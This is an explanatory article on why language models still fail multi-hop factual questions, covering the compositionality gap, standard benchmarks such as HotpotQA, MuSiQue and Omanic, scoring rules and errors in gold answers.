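# Multi-hop questions that language models still get wrong when they reason step by step

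## What a multi-hop question asks of a model, and how it can go wrong

A multi-hop question is one whose answer depends on two or more separate facts. For example, answering "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" requires the facts that Steven Spielberg directed the film and that he was born in 1946. Each step, normally the use of one fact, is called a hop, so this question has two. The question never names Spielberg, who is called the bridge entity because he is the answer to the first hop and the subject of the second.

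Researchers ask large language models questions like this. These models are programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It can answer at once, or it can first write out intermediate steps, called a chain-of-thought. At first, users had to ask for these steps in the prompt, the text they give the model. Developers now also train some models, called reasoning models, to write a long chain-of-thought before answering. They usually do this with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs. A trace is the text of one chain-of-thought, excluding the final answer.

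Writing out the steps removes most of the errors that models make when they answer immediately. Some errors remain, even in reasoning models and even when the model can state every fact involved. Some of these are failures of reasoning. In other cases the model failed to recall a fact it had stored, and sometimes a correct answer was marked wrong because the answer key had an error.

### One question, answered well and badly

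A correct trace for the *Jaws* question is "Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. Spielberg was born in 1946." The final answer is 1946. The traces below are made-up variations on this one, each with a different fault.

| What goes wrong | Trace | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge entity is missing | The director of *Jaws* was still in his twenties when the film came out in 1975, so he was probably born around 1948. | 1948 |
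| The bridge entity is wrong | George Lucas directed *Jaws*. Lucas was born in 1944. | 1944 |
| The question is split wrongly | Who wrote *Jaws*? Peter Benchley. When was Benchley born? In 1940. | 1940 |
| A similar but irrelevant fact gets in | Jeannot Szwarc directed *Jaws 2*, so the question is about Szwarc. | The year of Szwarc's birth |
| The final answer contradicts the steps | Steven Spielberg directed *Jaws*. Spielberg was born in 1946. | 1975 |

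Every fact in the Benchley trace is true, since he did write the novel behind the film, but the model has broken the question into the wrong sub-questions. This is called a decomposition error. The Szwarc trace also contains a true fact, but it is about the wrong film. That mistake is easiest to imagine when the prompt includes a paragraph about the sequel, *Jaws 2*. Text in a prompt that the answer does not need is called a distractor. The *Jaws 2* paragraph is a hard distractor because it resembles the needed evidence, while a paragraph on the feeding habits of sharks would be an easy one.

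A model can also make an error in one step and carry it through the rest, which is easier to see in a longer question. Suppose a model is asked who was president of the United States in the year the director of *Jaws* was born. Its trace finds Spielberg but turns his birth year from 1946 into 1964, so it names Lyndon Johnson instead of Harry Truman. The last step is correct for the year it was given, because Johnson was president in 1964. In a longer chain, an early error can pass through more steps.

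### Why the wrong answer does not show the cause

Missing knowledge means the model's weights do not encode a needed fact. In a recall failure, the weights encode the fact, but the model does not produce it at the hop that needs it. In a reasoning failure, the needed facts are available, but the model plans the wrong steps, picks the wrong fact, combines the facts incorrectly or misstates the result. The trace that reaches 1946 and then answers 1975 is a reasoning failure, and so is the Benchley trace if the model could have named Spielberg.

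Nobody can simply read facts off a model's weights, so we need a test for whether a model encodes a fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) use one based only on the model's behaviour. They take a passage from Wikipedia, cut it off just before the fact, and have the model complete the sentence. A second version keeps the passage but replaces its last sentence with a direct question. The model gets eight tries at each version, without writing any steps, and the fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to either version are right. For example, the prompt might be the opening of an encyclopedia article on *Jaws*, cut off after the words "directed by". A model that reliably adds "Steven Spielberg" counts as encoding the fact.

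Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it correctly answers four questions without the surrounding passage, two phrased in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. Their example is the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about the club. This matters for multi-hop questions because the chain determines the direction in which the model must recall each fact.

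Calderon and colleagues use "recall failure" more narrowly than the definition above, only for encoded facts that a model fails to recall even when it writes out its steps. The wider sense suits multi-hop questions better, because a model may answer a hop correctly when asked it separately but miss the same fact within a longer question. Passing the encoding test is good evidence that a fact is stored, but failing it is weaker evidence that the fact is absent, because the test's two tasks may miss some encoded facts, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge.

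Suppose a model answers the *Jaws* question with 1944, the year George Lucas was born. It may lack the knowledge that connects the film with Spielberg and have guessed another famous director of the same generation. This is unlikely for a film as well known as *Jaws*, but for an obscure one it would be the first thing to suspect. The error may instead be a recall failure, if the model would complete the encyclopedia sentence correctly every time but wrote "George Lucas" when the question described the director without naming him. Or it may be a reasoning failure, if the prompt contained both men's birth years and the model took the wrong one. The answer is 1944 in all three cases, so the score doesn't distinguish them.

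The trace only partly helps distinguish the three cases. It would probably reveal the third, because Spielberg's name would appear in it with the wrong year. The other two could both produce the words "George Lucas directed *Jaws*", so telling them apart requires asking the model separately who directed *Jaws*.

The answer key can also be wrong. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, and its gold answers are the ones the scorer counts as correct. If the gold answer to the *Jaws* question were mistakenly listed as 1947, a model that got both hops right would still be marked wrong.

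The distinction matters because the remedies differ. The remedy for missing knowledge is a larger model or broader training data. For recall failures, Calderon and colleagues suggest changing the later stages of training, which affect how a model uses the knowledge it already has. Neither remedy would obviously help a model that misreads the question.

### The compositionality gap

The usual way of comparing a model's success on the parts of a question with its success on the whole comes from *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (Press, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first circulated in 2022). They took the multi-hop questions for which a model could answer every hop and measured the share of full questions it still got wrong, which they called the compositionality gap. In an example from *Augmented Language Models* (Mialon, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), a model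 correctly states when a celebrity was born and died but gets their age at death wrong.

Press and colleagues chose facts that were unlikely to have appeared together in the training text, so that a model could not simply repeat an answer it had seen. One example is "Who won the Masters Tournament the year Justin Bieber was born?" Many pages give Bieber's birth year, 1994, or the winner of the 1994 tournament, José María Olazábal, but few are likely to mention both.

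One of their datasets, Compositional Celebrities, asks about celebrities' birthplaces. The version that *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) used has 14 types of question, each about some attribute of the birthplace, and only 117 countries serve as bridge entities, which makes the test tidy but narrow. A second dataset, Bamboogle, is more varied and much smaller. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) describes it as 125 two-hop questions that people wrote using Wikipedia and that a Google search does not answer directly.

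The models were from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so the results are now old. *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the models failed about 40% of two-hop questions even when they got both single hops right. Larger models in the family did no better on this measure, which surprised Press and colleagues. A larger model could still answer more multi-hop questions in total. Suppose a small model gets both hops right for 100 questions but fails 40 of them when asked the full two-hop question, and a larger model gets both hops right for 200 and fails 80. The larger model answers twice as many two-hop questions, but its failure rate is still 40% because the number of questions for which it gets both hops right has also doubled.

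Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its steps, narrowed the gap, and Press and colleagues improved on it with a method they called self-ask. Self-ask makes the model state each sub-question before answering it, rather than reason in continuous prose. The prompt opens with a few worked examples in a fixed layout. In the template reproduced by Learn Prompting, an educational site, it ends with the new question and the words "Are follow up questions needed here:". For *Jaws*, the model should continue with "Yes", write "Who directed *Jaws*?" after the label "Follow up", and put "Steven Spielberg" after the label "Intermediate answer". It should then use the same two labels for his year of birth and give its result after the words "So the final answer is".

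Because the labels mark where each sub-question begins and ends, a simple program can stop the model after each one, send it to a search engine and paste the result in as the intermediate answer. Press and colleagues found that this raised accuracy further. The gains over plain chain-of-thought were modest, at a few percentage points on three multi-hop benchmarks according to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024).

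The finding about size has not held up for newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap on four tasks with 100 examples each. Two tasks were about facts (the capital of the country where a park lies, the birth year of a book's author) and two were about words and numbers. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, though it did not fall between the models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning models had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation: 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek's reasoning model against 41% for its ordinary one. The two reasoning models were limited to 2,000 tokens (pieces of words) for their steps, which may have cut some of their reasoning short, but 18% is still a substantial gap for a model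 that writes out its steps.

The compositionality gap can include recall failures that look like failures to combine facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may answer a hop correctly once without having stable access to the fact, then fail to recall it when the same hop is part of a longer question.

### The standard question sets

Three collections of questions appear often in this research. All three come with Wikipedia paragraphs, some containing the needed facts and others included as distractors.

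Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) built HotpotQA by showing crowd workers pairs of related Wikipedia paragraphs and having them write questions that needed both, 112,779 in all. In the usual setting, the model receives the two paragraphs that hold the answer, mixed with eight distractors. In a harder setting, it has to search the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*. They built its 192,606 questions from hand-made templates and Wikidata, a database that stores facts as triples such as "*La La Land*, distributor, Summit Entertainment". Each question, such as "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?", therefore comes with the exact path of facts that leads to its answer.

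Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built MuSiQue, a dataset of 24,814 questions of two to four hops, by combining existing single-hop questions. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) become one question about who succeeded the first President of Namibia. Each question comes with 20 paragraphs, and the team removed questions that a model could answer without making every hop.

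Filtering is needed because some questions written to require several hops can be answered with fewer. One HotpotQA question is about the famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended bridge entity is Kurt Vonnegut, but only one person in the supplied paragraphs is best known for a satirical novel, so a reader can skip the first hop and still be right. Trivedi and colleagues reason that if a model gets each hop right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a question of *k* hops right with probability at most *p* to the power *k*. With *p* at 0.9, that is 0.81 for two hops and about 0.66 for four. A shortcut that goes straight to the last hop works with some probability *r*, however long the chain is. If *r* is 0.7, the shortcut is more accurate than making every hop at four hops, and the score on long questions is little evidence of multi-hop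 reasoning.

To remedy this, they deleted the bridge entity's name from the second question and tested whether a trained model could still answer it. If it could, they discarded the pair, and only 26.5% of the candidates for the second hop survived. The filter can only catch shortcuts that the filtering model could find, and that model, Longformer-Large, was small by current standards. A current model may also have already learned the answer in training.

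Experimenters choose whether the model may use stored knowledge. In a closed-book test, the model answers from its weights alone, without documents or search. A wrong answer to the Namibia question in such a test may come from missing knowledge, a recall failure or a reasoning failure. Other tests supply the documents. The MuSiQue prompt in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), for instance, gives the model 18 documents and instructs it to use nothing else and to mark the question as unanswerable if they do not contain the answer. The model then has to find the right sentences and combine them, so recall should matter much less, although a model can still disregard the instruction and answer from memory. Most closed-book studies and most studies that supply documents are therefore, in effect, measuring different skills under the same name.

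### What each kind of study holds fixed

No single experiment separates all of these faults, so researchers keep one factor fixed and see how the errors change. The simplest check keeps the model's answers and re-examines the gold answers and the scoring. Asking each hop separately, as Press and colleagues did, makes it possible to look only at questions whose single facts the model gets right. *Composition Collapse* is stricter and requires stable access to each fact. Other experiments give the same model the same question with and without written steps, so that any difference comes from the writing. Researchers can also control the facts themselves. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) teaches models about 100,000 individuals and then asks questions such as when somebody's friend was born. Related experiments change one fact in a trained model and ask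 about its consequences.

Putting every needed fact in the prompt removes most of the recall from the task. An experimenter can then add misleading text around those facts, or add more hops of the same type. Other studies leave the task unchanged and examine the model's written reasoning. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) labels where the reasoning goes wrong, and other work selects reasoning traces with correct steps and checks whether the final answer agrees with them. A model can also look facts up, which replaces recall with search and introduces new kinds of error. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) separate hops where the system never found the right passage from hops where it had the passage but failed to extract the fact.

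## Checking the tests: wrong gold answers, strict scoring and chance

A model's score can be misleading because a gold answer is wrong or because the scoring rule marks a correct answer as wrong. It can also be misleading when the model gets an answer right by guessing or skipping a hop. Sorting errors into recall and reasoning only makes sense for errors the model really made.

### How a right answer can score zero

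The strictest common scoring rule is exact match. The scorer usually converts the model's answer and the gold answer to lower case and removes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". The model's answer then gets 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise.

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow et al., 2025) gives an example from HotpotQA. The question is which Mexican and American film actress has Ethel Houbiers as her French voice. One supplied paragraph says that Houbiers dubs Penélope Cruz and Salma Hayek, and another gives Hayek's nationality. The gold answer is "Salma Hayek Pinault", the full name that opens the second paragraph. A model that answers "Salma Hayek", the name she works under, has combined the two paragraphs correctly but scores zero.

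The token F1 rule gives partial credit for shared words. The score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the gold answer, and *R* is the share of words in the gold answer that appear in the model's. For "Salma Hayek", *P* is 2/2 and *R* is 2/3, which gives 0.8. The table applies both rules to this answer and to three illustrative ones.

| Gold answer | Model's answer | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
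|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salma Hayek Pinault | Salma Hayek | Yes | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1946 | He was born in 1946 | Yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | one | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| University of Massachusetts Amherst | University of Massachusetts Boston | No | 0 | 0.75 |

The wrong university gets more credit than two of the right answers, so researchers often combine several rules. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) accepts a MuSiQue answer if it matches the gold answer or a listed alias, contains the gold answer and at most three extra words, or has a token F1 of at least 0.8. "Salma Hayek" just passes, but "He was born in 1946" still fails because it has four extra words.

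Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording, since the model only picks a letter, but a lucky guess counts as correct. With four options, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and picks at random on the rest will score about 70%. The options also include the right answer, so the test is a weaker check on recall.

Researchers can also have a second model judge whether each response is right, given the question and the gold answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, studied how this grading goes wrong as part of cleaning up SimpleQA, OpenAI's closed-book test of short and mostly single-hop factual questions. They had the model grade each response ten times, at a setting that makes its output vary, and then read the responses with the least consistent grades. The model had trouble grading approximate numbers, hedged replies and correct answers with added detail.

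One question asks how long P. N. Bhagwati served as Chief Justice of India. The gold answer was one year and 161 days. A model gave the dates of his term and a total of one year and 162 days, and the original grader marked it wrong. Haas and colleagues added acceptable ranges to the numerical gold answers, and this response then counted as correct. That change alone raised the main score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

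SimpleQA also gives a separate grade to questions that a model declines to answer, which can greatly change how models compare. Haas and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 answered only 19% of all questions correctly, against 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude attempted only about a third of the questions, and of the questions it attempted, it got 54% right, almost the same as Gemini's 56%. Scoring "I don't know" as a wrong answer would confuse caution with false recall.

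### Faulty questions

The most useful audit of HotpotQA is also by Vendrow and colleagues. They cleaned samples from fifteen well-known benchmarks, including HotpotQA, to make what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the gold answer if it was the only problem, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had too many reasonable answers.

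Of 250 HotpotQA questions, they removed 66 and corrected the gold answers of 6, so at least 29% were faulty. The true share may be higher, because the method cannot catch a faulty question if every model agrees with its gold answer. That is far more than in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, where Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of questions contain errors, as *Jais 3* (2026) reports. Most of the problems in the reading tests came from open-ended questions whose valid answers nobody could list in full.

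Cleaning HotpotQA removed nearly all of the models' errors. The models averaged 26.4 errors on the original 250 questions (about 11%) and 2.3 on the remaining 184 (just over 1%). Vendrow and colleagues attribute 91% of the original errors to the benchmark. Differences in wording, as with Salma Hayek, cannot explain many of these errors, because the researchers had already used GPT-4o to accept equivalent answers when scoring the original questions.

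The 91% figure probably favors the models slightly, because removing an ambiguous question also removes any real mistake a model made on it. Still, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, made no errors on the cleaned set. With only 184 questions, that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.6%.

For MuSiQue, the evidence comes from *A²Search* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which automatically checked for questions with more than one valid answer. For example, "Where did the director of *Jaws* go to school?" could be answered with either of two high schools or a university. The researchers had five models with a search tool answer each question 16 times, then removed answers that meant the same as the gold answer. Four other models judged by majority vote whether the search results supported each remaining answer.

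By this measure, 27.6% of MuSiQue's training questions have at least one other valid answer. The share was 19.0% across all 49,938 training questions checked, which came from MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA and a single-hop set. These figures are rough because they rest on models' judgments. They also come from searching all of Wikipedia, and a question with several answers there may have only one in the 20 paragraphs that MuSiQue supplies. Ambiguity should therefore make scores less reliable in closed-book and search experiments than in those that supply the documents.

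Single-hop factual benchmarks have similar faults. After removing duplicates and balancing the topics, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 SimpleQA questions left. They compared the gold answers with SimpleQA's reference pages and with the answers of models that could search, and dropped 145 questions (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That percentage doesn't apply to SimpleQA as a whole, because their earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a wrong gold answer makes a question look hard. Few errors can remain in the cleaned version, because models with search score almost perfectly on it.

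Two more faults particularly affect multi-hop questions. Gold answers go out of date. For example, a chain that passes through "the president of Namibia" now leads to a different person than it did in 2018. The supplied documents may also lack a needed fact. A later section describes work in which researchers labelled traces by hand and dropped some questions for this reason.

### Right once and right every time

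A single correct answer is weaker evidence than it looks, even when the question and scoring are sound. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weaker, using 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, 16 answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

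The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they got full credit for only 85.8% of families. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on families. If its errors had fallen at random, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would have been about 70% (0.978^16). Its actual family score is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a small number of families that it answers inconsistently.

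These numbers don't apply directly to multi-hop questions. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, such as miscounting objects in a picture. They also chose the original questions because at least one model had got them wrong. But the same distinction applies to facts, and it affects any study that first checks whether a model can answer each hop.

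Suppose a model produces each of two facts correctly 80% of the time. If it is asked for each fact once, it will get both right 64% of the time, and in those cases the experimenter will record that it knows both. To answer the two-hop question, the model has to produce both facts again, so it will succeed only 64% of the time even if it never makes a mistake in combining them. The compositionality gap would then be 36%, close to the 40% that Press and colleagues found for GPT-3 models.

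The calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to get each fact right and that each attempt is independent. Real facts are probably more like the exam's families, with some reliable and others not. If the model got half of the facts right every time and the other half 60% of the time, the average would still be 80%, but the gap would shrink to 28%.

An experimenter can remove the randomness by setting the model to always choose its most likely next word. The model will then give the same answer to the same prompt, but it may state a fact reliably under one wording and not under another, and a two-hop question always changes the wording. Asking about each hop several times in different ways is a better check. The encoding test of Calderon and colleagues does part of this by trying repeatedly.

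### What current models score

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested three 2026 models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) on the standard sets with the documents supplied. They used 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of the other two sets. They then deleted the evidence for one hop at a time and counted how often a model that had answered correctly no longer did. The table gives the average over the three models.

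| Question set | Correct with all documents | Correct answers lost when one hop's evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 87.4% | 27.4% |
| HotpotQA | 81.2% | 16.6% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 88.6% | 17.0% |

The three models differed by only 2.6 points on MuSiQue, so the best scored at most about 89%. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

The remaining error rates, between 11% and 19%, are too low to assume that every error is the model's own. On HotpotQA, the rate is lower than the share of questions that Vendrow and colleagues found faulty. The models in that earlier audit, all older and some small, averaged about 89% on their sample of the original questions, well above the 81% here. Newer models are unlikely to be worse at the task, so the difference probably comes from the scoring and the choice of questions. If faults in the benchmark again account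 for most of the HotpotQA errors, the models' own error rate there would be a few percent. MuSiQue is harder to judge because nobody has cleaned it in the same way.

Scores on MuSiQue also vary widely with the set-up, so a score means little unless it is reported with the model, the documents and the scoring rule. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 got 84 of 150 questions right (56%) when it was given all the supporting paragraphs and had to reply in a constrained short-answer format. In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model that had to search for its evidence scored 30.4% by exact match, falling from 40% on two-hop questions to 10% on four-hop ones.

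Correct answers can also be misleading, as the last column of the table shows. On HotpotQA, the models still found the answer in about five cases out of six without the evidence for a hop. They may have recalled the missing fact from their weights, found it elsewhere in the documents or guessed from a cue in the text. Deleting a similar amount of irrelevant text barely changed the scores, so the missing evidence caused the losses that did occur.

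Tao and colleagues then rebuilt the MuSiQue questions with invented names, so that stored knowledge would be of little use, and added complete chains of facts leading to wrong answers. The models lost 94.4% of their correct answers when one hop's evidence was deleted. With all the evidence present, their accuracy was between 68.5% and 83.5%. Some of the drop from 87% may reflect the loss of shortcuts, but the added chains also make the questions harder, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

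## Asking each hop alone, then the whole question

Press and colleagues measure the compositionality gap by asking a model each hop of a question alone, then the whole question. Only questions whose hops the model answered correctly count towards the gap.

When a model answers every hop correctly but gets the whole question wrong, missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. The failure could still come from recall, reasoning or a fault in the test. The design excludes questions where the model gets a hop wrong. If the model still answers one of those correctly as a whole, it has probably guessed or found a way around the hop.

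### Omanic's four-hop questions

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) applied the design to 967 four-hop questions, each with a gold answer for every hop. Their worked example starts from the author of the play *Candida* and ends with an Irish political party.

| Hop | Question | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who wrote *Candida*? | Bernard Shaw |
| 2 | What was Shaw's country of citizenship? | Ireland |
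| 3 | How many different committees of three can seven candidates form? | 35 |
| 4 | Which Irish party dates from 35 years before 1968? | Fine Gael |

The whole question combines these hops without naming Shaw, Ireland or the number 35. Every question has at least one mathematical hop like the third, so Omanic tests arithmetic as well as factual knowledge.

To build the set, Gu and colleagues took answers from two-hop MuSiQue questions, looked up connected facts in Wikidata and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new hops around them. They discarded questions that at least two of four small models could answer. Ten students then spent about 300 hours checking 1,172 candidates against Wikipedia, and 967 passed. Because of the filter, the scores are a poor measure of how often models fail on ordinary questions. As with SimpleQA, selecting hard questions also tends to select questions with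 wrong gold answers, but the students' checks should have caught most of those.

The main test is multiple choice. Each hop has four options, and the whole question uses the options of its last hop. In the *Candida* example, these are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin. All four are Irish parties, so a model that works out the 35 can pick the one founded in 1933 without knowing who wrote *Candida*. It would need the first two hops only if the options were hidden.

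### Accuracy on the hops and on the whole

Gu and colleagues prompted the model either to give only the letter of an option (the direct setting) or to think step by step before answering. When they asked each hop separately, they filled in the gold answers to earlier hops, so that a mistake on hop 1 could not affect hop 2.

The table gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, none of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. The "Product" column is the four hop accuracies multiplied together, a figure calculated from Gu and colleagues' results but not reported by them.

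| Model and setting | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 85.6% | 87.0% | 84.8% | 66.1% | 41.7% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.4, chain-of-thought | 93.8% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 79.6% | 66.2% | 70.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.6% | 88.3% | 87.5% | 68.5% | 47.9% | 55.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain-of-thought | 93.6% | 95.9% | 93.4% | 80.1% | 67.1% | 73.1% |
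| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct | 89.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% | 66.2% | 44.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain-of-thought | 94.4% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 78.4% | 65.4% | 72.6% |

Chain-of-thought raised these models' accuracy on the whole question by 18 to 28 points. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest of all the models tested, at just under 77% with written steps.

In the direct setting, the prompt asked models not to write out their reasoning. GPT-5.4's replies averaged 13 tokens, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 611, so Claude was often writing out some reasoning anyway. GPT-5.4's results therefore give the cleaner comparison.

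Scores were much lower without the multiple-choice options. By exact match, GPT-5.4 with written steps got 27.1%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, got 44.5%. Strict scoring accounts for some of that drop. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 20.7% to 14.8% by exact match when it wrote its steps, and Gu and colleagues found that the scorer often could not extract its answers from long prose. But the options also help a model that is stuck, so the multiple-choice figures probably overstate how often models complete all four hops.

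### What multiplying the hops can show

The product relies on the same assumptions as Trivedi and colleagues' estimate for MuSiQue, and on the model never making a mistake in combining the hops. For GPT-5.4 with chain-of-thought, the product is 0.938 × 0.957 × 0.927 × 0.796, or about 66%, and the model scored 70.8% on the whole question. The whole-question score is at least as high as the product in all six rows.

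Another of Gu and colleagues' analyses suggests that models do lose accuracy when they combine the hops, although these totals do not show this. They grouped the questions by how many hops a model got wrong and measured accuracy on the whole question in each group, averaging over the models. When a model got every hop right, its direct accuracy on the whole question was only about 60%. Chain-of-thought added 21.9 points, leaving about 18% of these questions wrong.

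The two results are compatible because models also get many questions right after failing a hop. Suppose GPT-5.4, when it writes out its steps, gets all four hops right on 66% of the questions and answers 82% of those correctly, in line with the average. Those answers would contribute 54 percentage points to its score. To reach 70.8%, it must also correctly answer about half of the questions where it missed at least one hop. The answer options make this possible. In the *Candida* example, a model can miss both of the first two hops and still choose Fine Gael.

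The model may not need to do that well. If its errors on different hops tend to fall on the same questions, it gets all four hops right more often than the product suggests. It could do so on as many as 80% of questions, its accuracy on the hardest hop. It would then need only 27% on the rest, barely better than guessing among four options. So a total that matches the product is weak evidence that a model combines facts without loss.

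Lucky guesses explain some of the failures on questions where the model answered every hop correctly. If a model knows the answer to a hop for a share *k* of the questions and picks at random from the four options for the rest, its accuracy on that hop is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. Applying this formula to GPT-5.4's direct accuracies, it would know all four hops for only 29% of the questions, although it gets all four right on 42%. Roughly 30% of the questions where it gets every hop right would then include a lucky guess. With written steps, that share is about 14%.

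If the model combined facts perfectly, but guessed at random on every question where it had gotten a hop right by luck, it would get about 77% of the no-error group right when answering directly and 89% with written steps. Gu and colleagues' averages were about 60% and 82%. Lucky guesses on the hops could therefore account for a little more than half of the shortfall in both settings, but not the rest. This is a rough estimate, because it compares one model's hop accuracies with an average over many models, and real guesses are seldom random.

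The fourth hop complicates the comparison further. Even with "Ireland" and "35" filled in, the model has to subtract 35 from 1968 and then name the party founded in 1933. It may know that Fine Gael was founded in 1933 and still be unable to name the party from the date. Calderon and colleagues found the same problem of direction with Oasis and the Boardwalk club. Omanic therefore counts some failures to combine steps as single-hop errors, and these lower the product even though each hop is asked alone.

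### Which errors written steps removed

The benefit of chain-of-thought shrank as the number of failed hops rose. With three hops wrong, it barely changed accuracy (−0.7 points). Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor, meaning that writing the steps helps a model use facts it has but cannot supply the ones it lacks. That is plausible, although a failed hop does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights. Questions with three failed hops are also probably faulty more often than other questions.

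Chain-of-thought also improved GPT-5.4's accuracy on the separate hops, by 8 to 9 points on each of the first three and by 13.6 on the fourth. These improvements alone would raise the product of the hop accuracies by 24.5 points, from 41.7% to 66.2%, while the score on the whole question rose by 21.6 points. Much of what looks like better combining could therefore be better recall and arithmetic within each hop. The gain in the no-error group suggests that written steps also help with combining, but that group includes questions where the model guessed a hop correctly, and writing out the steps gives it a second chance to work that hop out.

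Gu and colleagues also measured how much errors on earlier hops affect later ones. They compared hops that followed gold answers with hops that followed the model's own answers, leaving out hops that don't depend on earlier ones, such as the committee calculation. In the direct setting, the error rate on the fourth hop was 28.3% after gold answers and 33.0% after the model's own. Chain-of-thought lowered the error rate at every hop, but errors still built up towards the end.

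The difference of 4.7 points is small compared with the 28.3% that models got wrong even with correct inputs, so most errors on the last hop did not come from earlier errors. The answer options may again be part of why the difference is small. A model that wrongly gives Shaw's country of citizenship as France, and is then offered four Irish parties, can use them to detect the error or can ignore the country. Without options, an early error would probably cause more errors on the last hop.

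A training experiment also hints that the model often had the facts already. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 25.7% on the whole questions when it answered directly, about what random guessing would give. Training it on 10,296 machine-written questions of the same kind raised this to 53.6%. But the untrained model reached 56.4% when told to think step by step, an instruction that contains no facts. Its low starting score is partly due to how the questions were selected, since Qwen3-8B was one of the four models that Gu and colleagues used to filter out easy ones.

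They also measured the model's confidence using entropy, which is low when a model puts most of its probability on one option and high when it spreads it over several. They gave Qwen3-8B the whole question and the gold answers to the earlier hops, then had it answer the next hop directly. Before training, the model became less certain as it moved along the chain, but after training it became more certain as it went. Gu and colleagues conclude that the training mainly taught the model to use earlier answers to narrow down later ones. Entropy doesn't show whether the favored option is correct, so the accuracy figures are the better evidence.

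### The same test with reasoning off

The shortfall without written steps looks much larger under a stricter version of the design. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open models, from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, with reasoning turned off. They built chains of up to six hops from Wikidata facts about well-known people, places and things, with 200 chains for each length. One of their examples is the *Jaws* question. A chain counted for a model only if the model had answered every hop correctly when asked each one separately.

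When a question combined two facts the model knew, accuracy on the whole question was between 37% and 64%. With four or more hops, it was 12% or lower. Multiplying the accuracies on each hop would not predict these scores, because the test used only hops the model had already got right.

Omanic's no-error group did far better with four hops, at about 60%. Its multiple-choice options explain some of the difference, because random guessing scores 25% and the options let models skip hops. Detkov and colleagues, by contrast, removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked two non-neighboring entities or an earlier name contained a later one. The models also differ, and some of Omanic's wrote a good deal of text in the direct setting.

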